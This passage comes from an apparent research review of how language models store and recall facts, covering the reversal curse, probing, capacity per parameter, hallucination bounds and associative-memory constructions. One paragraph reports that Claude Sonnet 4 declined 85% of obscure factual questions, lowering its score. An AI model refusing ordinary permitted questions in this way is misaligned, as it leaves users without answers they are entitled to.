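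In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can run with its reasoning on or off. They first replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less. The model therefore benefits from extra computation even when the added text is meaningless. But making the filler longer eventually stopped helping, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

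The content of the reasoning matters too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name at first but the right one after it received its own list of the earlier kings. This list helps partly because the model only has to continue a sequence, but the facts also worked better than filler on average over both sets of questions.

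Recalling related facts can also mislead the model. On the first set of questions, it answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

Models may also be able to get better at recalling stored facts. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

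### The reversal curse

A model may answer a question about a fact in one direction and fail in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities, who could not have appeared in the pre-training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two sets of sentences. One set put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the other put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. They then asked about the facts in both directions, using new wordings.

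| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction (%) | Accuracy in reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

For the facts with the name first, a model given the description assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and adding examples of other facts in both orders did not help. But a model can easily work out that B is A when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the failure concerns what it learns from training.

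Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. They used 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs for which GPT-4 could name the parent when given the celebrity. Given the parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that when a model learns to predict text from left to right, the sentence "A is B" trains it to produce B after A but does not directly train it to produce A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified model in which separate blocks of a weight matrix store the two directions. Training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero, so this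 model has no stored reverse fact to recall.

Calderon and colleagues instead described the reversal curse in large models as a failure of recall. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded but the reverse ones for only 74%. Its reverse score is still far above GPT-3's near-zero scores, perhaps because training data often contains real facts in both orders. With multiple-choice questions, nine of the 13 models did better in reverse, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The researchers argued that a model without the reverse association should fail in either format.

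The argument is incomplete because the answer options change what the model has to do. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed can read "Love and Money" among the choices, recall the members in the forward direction, from the band's name, and pick the band that fits. It can do this even if it stores nothing that leads from Paterson to the band.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence of such a process using the same kind of invented celebrities. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sentences that gave the name before the description, then asked which name fitted a description. The model scored 2.7% on open questions but 78.3% when given four options. After training with the description first, it scored 86.1% on open questions but only 31.4% with options, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they asked similar models to write down a relevant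 fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name. Starting from a name helps only if training has taught the model to go from names to descriptions.

Lin and colleagues also saw the curse as mainly a problem of backward recall. But their result fits equally well with a model that stores only the forward association and uses the answer options to make up for the missing backward one. Thinking reduces GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2, and it might work in a similar way. The model could propose several bands and check what it recalls about each.

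Work on remedies also suggests that models need to learn the two directions separately. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved reverse answers by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names left intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that other training methods reduced the curse only when they explicitly required the model to predict the first entity as well. Even then, the models seemed to store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries, with little sign of one representation that served both.

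### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

Probes of a model's activations give further evidence that it stores facts it doesn't produce. Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe picked out Volvo Buses as the maker of the B58, also tested whether such a probe could improve a model's answers. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always taking the most probable next token gave the right answer 21.2% of the time on average. Sampling 1,000 answers and taking the one the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%.

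When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever the model had failed to produce it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Calderon and colleagues suggest that this hidden knowledge may simply depend on context, and that a better prompt could bring it out. The probe experiments cannot rule this out because they used only one wording of each question.

As with multiple-choice options, some of the information the probe uses may come from what the model associates with the candidate answer, which the question alone might never bring up. Calderon and colleagues compare recall failures to having a word on the tip of your tongue. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) points out, however, that in people such states are only a minority of the cases in which someone recognises a word after failing to recall it.

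### One store of facts or several

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) argue in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a language model has different encodings of a fact for different tasks, such as answering an open question or judging whether a statement is true. In an ordinary database, by contrast, every question about the capital of France leads to the same entry. Their claim challenges the assumption we have made so far, that a model either stores a fact or does not.

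Their first experiment followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions, or checkpoints. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If all the tasks draw on one store, a model that can retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it has mastered. We can write this prediction as

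E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other tasks), E(t))

E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact f on task t. E(f, other tasks) is the first at which it does so on any other task. E(t) is the first checkpoint at which it reliably retrieves at least 25% of the facts on task t. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable fact-task pairs, and for 50.3% of pairs in a 32-billion-parameter model.

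But at E(t), the checkpoint where a task counts as mastered, the model may still fail on up to three quarters of the facts. Many violations could therefore occur even if the model has a single store but is still learning to use it for that task. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Facts that the model first retrieved in multiple choice often failed to appear in sentence completion at the expected time, while those it first retrieved in completion transferred much better. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing from options may require less knowledge of a fact than producing it.

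Their second experiment looked for the parts of a model that support one fact in one task. For each such pair they trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which attention heads and MLP neurons to keep and which to remove. The training minimised a sum of four terms:

L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + βL_spar

The first term tests whether the selected parts are necessary. If the mask targets the open question about the capital of France, removing those parts should lower the probability of "Paris" towards chance.

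The second test uses activation patching to check whether the selected parts are sufficient. The researchers replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless tokens, then restore only the selected parts' activations from a run with the original prompt. If they are sufficient, the probability of "Paris" should return to its original level.

The third term, for specificity, penalises the mask if either intervention affects the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the number of selected parts small.

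Elhelo and colleagues then tested the masks on new wordings. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, removing the selected parts reduced accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the selected activations recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless tokens. The pattern was similar in a larger model, Gemma 2 27B.

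In the main experiment, masks for different tasks could not share any parts. Without this restriction, the neurons that two tasks shared still made up, on average, only about 5% of the neurons selected for one or both. This is more than the 0.4% expected by chance, so there may be a small shared core.

Elhelo and colleagues also used the masks to study chain-of-thought. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the parts for a task reduced direct accuracy by 20–72% on questions about which country a landmark is in, but reduced accuracy with chain-of-thought by only 12–30%. Removing the parts for the most damaging other task reduced direct accuracy by at most 8%, but accuracy with chain-of-thought by 11–31%. They infer that reasoning helps by drawing on the encodings for several tasks. But the second comparison is uneven, because training penalised a mask for harming direct answers in other tasks and not for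 harming chain-of-thought.

The masks might reveal separate storage or only separate routes to the same store. Elhelo and colleagues considered a model with one shared store and a separate readout mechanism for each task. In such a model, removing a task's readout would damage every fact in that task, and removing a stored fact would damage that fact in every task. They observed neither, so the parts they found must depend on both the fact and the task. They argue that any readout that depends on both already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction between storage and readout "does not affect our conclusion".

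This rules out a readout that treats all facts alike, but the model could still have one shared store with a separate route for each fact and task. Suppose one group of neurons links France to Paris, and separate groups carry that information to the open question and the multiple-choice question. Removing the neurons on the first route would affect only the open question, which is consistent with the experiment. The search would avoid the shared neurons because removing them would harm both tasks, which the specificity term penalises. Restoring activations cannot show whether the store is shared either, because neurons anywhere along the route may carry an answer that earlier weights supplied.

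The masks show that a model can lose a fact in one task and keep it in another. This complicates the distinction between encoding and recall. If a model completes a Wikipedia passage but cannot answer a question about the same fact, it may be unable to retrieve the stored fact from the question, or it may lack a version of the fact that works for questions. To test more directly whether tasks share one stored copy of a fact, researchers could reverse the goal of the specificity term and search for a small set of parts whose removal damages that fact in every task while leaving other facts intact.

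## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

If a model stores facts in its parameters, the number of parameters must limit how many facts it can store. Researchers measure this limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among eight takes three bits. A model's capacity in bits per parameter is the number of bits of factual information it has learned, divided by its number of parameters.

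No one can count the facts a commercial model holds, because no one knows every fact in its training text or how many of them it could have guessed. The two best-known measurements come from small models that researchers trained on random data, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn. One gave about 2 bits per parameter and the other about 3.6.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

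Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to generate short biographies of fictional people. The program picks each person's attributes at random from fixed lists, so the number of options in a list determines how many bits of information that attribute contains.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
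| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this follows from the employer and adds no bits. Learning which names are in use adds another 4 bits per person, because the program draws only 10 million names from 160 million possibilities, or one in 16.

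A model may learn only part of this. Let q be the probability that it assigns to all of a person's correct attributes, given the name. Then

bits learned = 47.6 − log₂(1/q)

A model that assigns probability 1 to the correct value of every attribute has q = 1 and scores all 47.6 bits, while one that guesses at random scores none. If the model only narrows the birth city from 200 options to 10 equally likely ones, including the correct city, its score falls by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Predicting the words around the facts, such as "received mentorship and guidance from", does not add to the score.

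Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. They counted each appearance of a fact in training, in any wording, as one exposure. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the models reached a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. A single pass through a web-sized text collection can provide a million exposures to a famous fact and only one to an obscure fact.

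With 1,000 exposures, capacity hardly depended on the architecture. Even models without any MLP layers stored about as much as complete ones, so attention matrices can store facts too. But with 100 exposures, removing the MLPs reduced capacity by more than a third. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

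The other text in the training data mattered far more. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Starting every useful text with a marker, similar to the site name on a web page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The figure of 2 bits therefore applies to a model trained on little except facts, each repeated many times.

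Stored bits are not always usable. Models that saw each biography in only one wording stored nearly as many bits as models that saw more than one, but in earlier work by the same researchers, such single-wording models could answer almost no questions about the people.

### Memorizing random sequences

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style models on data that contained no facts or language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits of information and a sequence carries 704. Since there is no pattern to learn, a model can predict a sequence better than chance only by memorizing it. If the trained model assigns probability p to a sequence, it has memorized 704 − log₂(1/p) bits of it.

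The researchers added sequences until the total amount stored stopped rising. Models with 16-bit parameters levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

Several differences could explain why this figure is higher than 2. Every memorized token counts toward it, whereas a model trained on biographies also needs parameters for English sentences, which aren't counted. A random sequence also always appears in the same order, and the model only has to continue it, whereas the biography model must be able to produce a person's university from the name in many wordings and sentence orders.

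The studies also differ in training time. The largest model in the main results, with 6.9 million parameters, reached capacity at about 36,000 sequences. If the reported batch size of 2,048 refers to sequences, each one appeared more than 50,000 times in training, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Neither study separated these effects. Both capacity estimates are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold, because training may not find the most efficient way to use the parameters.

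Even at the higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can memorize very little of its training text. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could hold about 29 billion bits, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so that is about 0.002 bits per token. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that this happens more often when the model is larger, the passage appeared more often in training, or the prompt is longer. But a model can also complete a passage correctly by using its general knowledge of language. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough text without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

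### From bits to facts

If a university's founding year could be any of 500 years with equal probability, storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Dividing 9 by the model's capacity in bits per parameter gives the number of parameters needed per fact. A 7-billion-parameter model could then hold the following numbers of founding years.

| Capacity (bits per parameter) | Parameters per founding year | Total bits in a 7-billion-parameter model | Founding years it could hold |
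|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (biographies, 100 exposures) | 9.0 | 7 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 2 (biographies, 1,000 exposures) | 4.5 | 14 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 3.6 (random sequences) | 2.5 | 25 billion | 2.8 billion |

These are averages and don't mean that a particular group of four or five parameters holds each year. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to learn which universities exist, and it treats all 500 years as equally likely. Founding years cluster in recent centuries, so a typical one carries somewhat less than 9 bits.

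Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They put the combined length at no more than 20.5 billion words and assume, without measuring it, that each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average.

Experiments with real facts give a much lower estimate. Lu, Li and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, 2024) trained models on company records and on Wikidata, a public database. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and they estimated that memorizing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

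That is 67 parameters per fact, so a 7-billion-parameter model would hold only about 100 million facts. The stricter standard and the smaller number of exposures probably explain part of the gap, and many Wikidata entries are longer than a four-digit year. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the study's largest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

Lu and colleagues found that training a model on a set of facts in both directions, such as from company to legal representative and back, used about as much capacity as training it on two unrelated sets. This fits the evidence from the reversal curse that models store the two directions separately.

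### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, we should be able to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, tests this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for founding years. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of their work. A model can't work out these facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. The main analysis leaves out 89 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers.

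Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and the line explained 91% of the variance in scores. The line also gives a rough estimate of a model's undisclosed size from its score, with a 90% interval from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

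Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their parameters for each token, so they help test whether capacity depends more on total parameters or on active ones. Across 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance in the score, and the number active per token explained 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but had only 1.3 times less capacity than ordinary models of the same total size.

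Li also asked whether newer models hold more facts per parameter. On many benchmarks, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago, and under one proposed law, capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If this held for facts, factual scores at a fixed model size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month.

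Factual density has thus not measurably increased, though a small gain is possible. The top of the interval would equal the effect of making a model 1.8 times larger every year, compared with about 11 times under the proposed law.

The size estimates are much less reliable than the trend. *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by the LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC, re-examined the first version of the study, which had put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, but its code set negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models, which guess more, so scores appeared to rise more slowly with size, and high-scoring models received enormous size estimates. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers.

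Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. The finding of no gain over time held in every check. Li replied that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

A model can store a fact and still not give it as an answer, and the test counts a refusal as a failure. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%, so much of the drop may come from refusals rather than missing facts.

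Failures of recall, such as those that thinking can repair, have the same effect. Thinking adds no parameters, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which on Li's scale is equivalent to making the model about 12 times larger. We therefore can't conclude from a low score that a fact is absent from the parameters.

### Rare facts

Larger models mostly gain rarer facts, because smaller models already know the common ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on both model size and the frequency of a topic. They asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had an automated system check whether the references were real and accurate. A score between 0 and 1 combined accuracy with relevance to the topic. The best fit was

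score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. For a topic with 1.2 million works, such as climate change, the formula predicts a score of 0.26 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for a 405-billion-parameter one. For a topic with 32 works, such as preventing school dropout in rural areas, it predicts 0.04 and 0.35. Ten times as many works on a topic raises the predicted score about as much as doubling the model's size.

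Model size alone explained 42% of the variance, and topic frequency explained a further 18%. Similarly, the papers that Llama 3.1 405B recalled correctly were less widely cited, with a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Smith and colleagues explain this through superposition. In their view, a model can recall a fact only if the fact's signal stands out from the interference of other facts. Mentioning the fact more often in training strengthens its signal, and adding parameters reduces the interference. The results are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

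The number of works is also an imperfect measure of frequency. A topic with 32 works has only 32 correct references, so finding ten of them would be hard even if each were well known. Bojie Li's results suggest that recall depends on how often the individual fact appears in text, rather than how often its subject does. For prominent subjects, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, probably because many texts that name a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

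### Facts that training never showed

Some errors would remain even if a model had unlimited capacity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* a lower bound on how often a base model states falsehoods about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The bound depends on the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

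The model could in principle memorize every birthday it saw only once. The number of these birthdays matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the training text. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample appear only once, the next example has roughly a one in five chance of being new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that states birthdays as readily as its training text does has to guess when asked about a new person, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

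With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/m with how often those answers occur in the training data.

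The correction terms can be large. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for 1 million. For 10,000 examples it is negative and therefore uninformative.

The proof makes strong assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the options and independently of all other answers, so that nothing else the model knows can help. The only other valid response is "I don't know".
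- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training data contains no errors.
- Test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

Kalai and colleagues argue that more realistic data, with errors and several wordings per fact, would probably lead to more mistakes. But the first assumption matters a great deal, because many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's nationality can often be guessed from their name, so a model can get some of these facts right without having seen them.

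The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, which did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Avoiding this, it notes, requires a further assumption about how probable those statements are.

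The bound applies mainly to base models because they tend to be calibrated. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave its more probable answers too much or too little total weight, rescaling them would improve its predictions. Later training can increase δ. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model's δ is large. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce false answers without adding facts, by teaching the model to decline when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give zero for a refusal, as they do for a wrong answer.

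## What has been proved about storing facts in weights

Trained models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, but we can't learn from such measurements whether other weights could store more, or how weights store facts. Researchers have partly answered both questions for very small transformers. They either construct weights and prove that these store a given set of facts, or prove that any model with too few parameters must get some facts wrong.

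### Signal and cross-talk

Most of this theory starts from the linear associative memory, which is how ROME treats an MLP matrix. The simplest way to build one is to multiply each value by its key and add up the results:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Suppose we want to store three capitals with the following vectors.

| Subject | Key | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | Paris | (1, 0, 0) |
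| Germany | (0, 1) | Berlin | (0, 1, 0) |
| Italy | (0.6, 0.8) | Rome | (0, 0, 1) |

With these values, the rows of W are the three keys. To look up Germany's capital, we multiply W by (0, 1) and get (0, 1, 0.8). The dot product of this output with each value gives a score of 0 for Paris, 1 for Berlin and 0.8 for Rome, so the memory correctly returns Berlin. Berlin's score is the signal, and Rome's is cross-talk, which arises because the keys for Germany and Italy overlap. The margin is the difference between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score, here 0.2.

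The three keys fit into two dimensions only because they can overlap, which is called superposition. Random keys and values of length 1 in d dimensions also overlap, and two such vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√d. Each stored fact therefore adds an error of about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d to the score of a typical wrong answer. The errors are positive or negative at random, so K of them add up to about √K/d. This stays below the signal of 1 as long as K is below about d², the number of entries in W.

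Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) made this argument rigorous in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They proved that W almost certainly recalls all K facts if d² is larger than K times some power of log K. If the keys had to be perpendicular, W could store only d facts. The theorem assumes that no two subjects share an answer. When many subjects share one, their overlaps with the query all add to that answer's score, and the capacity can fall to about d facts.

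They also proved that an MLP with m neurons can store about md facts. In both cases, capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors.

### The minimum number of parameters

No method of storage can do much better than this. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a short proof that works by counting. If each of K keys can have any of V values, there are V^K possible sets of facts. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings, and it needs a different setting for each set of facts. So 2^(bP) must be at least V^K, and taking logarithms gives

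P ≥ K log₂V / b

Storing one of 1,024 possible answers for each of 1,000 subjects takes at least 10,000 bits. That is 625 parameters if the model uses all 16 bits of each, or 5,000 if it stores only 2 bits per parameter.

The bound applies to a model that must be able to store any set of facts, however random. Facts with a pattern can take less space. The bound also depends on b staying fixed. Other researchers have proved that about √K parameters are enough to memorize K facts. This is consistent with the bound because, as Nichani and colleagues point out, each of those parameters then needs about √K bits. Storing a million facts this way would take roughly a thousand parameters, each precise to roughly a thousand bits.

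When a model is too small to store all the facts, it does best to store the most common ones. Nichani and colleagues proved that a memory of B bits must lose accuracy on everything beyond the B/log₂V most frequent facts. For example, if a fact's frequency falls with its rank r as 1/r^1.5, the resulting lower limit on the loss is proportional to 1/√B, so halving that limit takes four times the memory. This fits the finding that larger models mainly gain rarer facts.

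### Facts in attention or in the MLP

A transformer also has to find the subject and the relation in its prompt. Nichani and colleagues modelled this with sequences that contain one subject token and one relation token, such as "France" and "capital", among random noise tokens. A one-layer transformer reads the sequence and has to give the answer. Its embeddings are random and fixed, so it can store facts only in its attention and MLP matrices.

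Either attention or the MLP can provably store the facts. If attention stores them, its value and output matrices map each subject and each relation to the sum of the embeddings of all its possible answers. "France" then raises the scores of "Paris", "French" and "euro", while "capital" raises those of "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". "Paris" scores highest because both words raise its score. If the MLP stores the facts, attention only adds the embeddings of "France" and "capital", and the MLP maps their sum to "Paris".

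The proofs assume that no two relations share an answer. The attention version is also efficient only if each relation has few possible answers compared with the number of relations.

When such models were trained, the number of facts they could store grew in proportion to their total number of parameters. Within limits, larger attention matrices could make up for a smaller MLP. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that larger models lost little capacity when their MLPs were removed. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't require facts to be stored in the MLPs.

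These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For a simplified model, Nichani and colleagues also proved that training eventually learns every fact. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model goes through a stage in which it ignores the subject, so when asked for the capital of France, it names a random capital. But this proof uses perpendicular embeddings, which rule out the dense storage described above. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by analysing training with overlapping embeddings, and shows that training reaches the best possible capacity under certain conditions.

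### Why a memory inside a transformer needs a margin

Garcia and colleagues showed that we can rewrite almost any MLP as an associative memory. Let φ(x) be the neuron activations for input x, so that the MLP's output is W₂φ(x). Take K inputs xᵢ and the outputs yᵢ that the MLP gives for them. Then for any input z,

MLP(z) = (1/K) Σᵢ yᵢ s(xᵢ, z), where s(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀC⁻¹φ(z)

The output for z is thus a sum of the stored outputs, each weighted by how similar z is to the input that produced it. This kind of similarity function is called a kernel. C is the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the K inputs, and it corrects for directions that many inputs share, as C does in ROME. The proof uses the fact that yᵢ = W₂φ(xᵢ), so the average of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is W₂C, and multiplying by C⁻¹ leaves W₂.

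The identity holds whenever C has an inverse, even for an MLP with random weights, so it is not evidence that training creates a memory. The identity is useful because it reduces designing a fact-storing MLP to choosing a similarity function with little cross-talk.

Garcia and colleagues chose one that is approximately the square of the dot product. They obtain it by multiplying the input by two random matrices and multiplying the two results entry by entry. Squaring reduces partial overlaps more than full matches. In the capitals example, the overlap of 0.8 between Germany and Italy becomes 0.64, so Germany's margin grows from 0.2 to 0.36.

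For random keys and values, they proved that

smallest margin ≥ 1 − c√(K log K / (md))

where c is a constant. The margin is positive once md is larger than c²K log K. An MLP with P parameters can therefore store a number of facts of order P / log P. For K facts with K possible answers, the counting bound is also of order K log K, so the construction needs only a constant factor more parameters than the minimum. The match is less exact in bits. The counting bound assumes a fixed number of bits per parameter, while the researchers' proof for the construction allows this number to grow with log d.

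A positive margin is enough for correct recall if the MLP receives exactly the right key. Inside a transformer, the key is inexact because attention also puts some weight on irrelevant tokens. Suppose that attention delivers (0.4, 1) for Germany instead of (0, 1). In the first version of the example, Berlin still scores 1, but Rome now scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.04, so the MLP returns Rome.

Garcia and colleagues saw this effect in trained models. They placed MLPs that stored 2,048 facts after a separately trained attention layer, and froze both. An MLP on its own recalled every fact as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the combined model did so only once the margin was clearly positive. Their capacity theorem for a whole transformer layer therefore assumes that the error from attention stays below a limit that tightens as the number of facts grows.

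For the same number of facts, their best construction needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than their implementation of the one by Nichani and colleagues, and 15 to 63 times fewer inside a transformer. Their best construction fits its matrices to the facts by least squares, but the capacity theorem covers only a simpler version with random matrices. Standalone MLPs trained in the ordinary way stored the same facts with 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the best construction. The theory is better at explaining how capacity grows with size than how much a trained model can hold.

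The researchers also had to remove the residual connection around attention and fix attention's value and output matrices to keep the facts in the MLP. Without these restrictions, a layer of the same size could store two to eight times as many facts, apparently because attention memorized some of them.

Editing is easy when the facts are confined to one MLP. In a one-layer model that had learned 16,384 pairs of books and authors, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts by building a new MLP and swapping it in. The swap scored 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best method that modifies existing weights, on a measure that combines whether the edited facts changed, including in new wordings, and whether the others stayed the same. The swap works because the researchers had decided in advance where the facts would be, which no one can do for an existing large model.

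### Facts in the embeddings

The constructions so far all treat the embeddings as given, but in a real model, training adjusts them too. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes if the embeddings themselves can store facts.

Their setting has N subjects and R relations, and each relation matches every subject with a different answer from one shared list of N entities. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store all NR facts with an embedding dimension of

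d = 6R log₂N + 1

and an MLP whose width grows only as R log N. With 4,096 subjects and eight relations, d is 6 × 8 × 12 + 1 = 577.

The construction gives each entity a code of 6 log₂N entries, each 1 or −1. Random codes of this length are different enough to tell apart. A subject's embedding concatenates the codes of its R answers and ends with a 0. The embedding of relation number j is all zeros except for a j in the last place. Attention adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives all R answers along with j, which identifies the correct one.

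For each entry v of each code, the MLP computes

[v − g]₊ − [−v − g]₊

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero. The gate g depends on j. It is 0 for the code that the question asks about and at least 2 for all the others. When g is 0, the formula gives back v. When g is 2 or more, both brackets are zero because v is only 1 or −1. Adding up the results leaves the code of the right answer. This MLP contains no facts and would work unchanged for any others.

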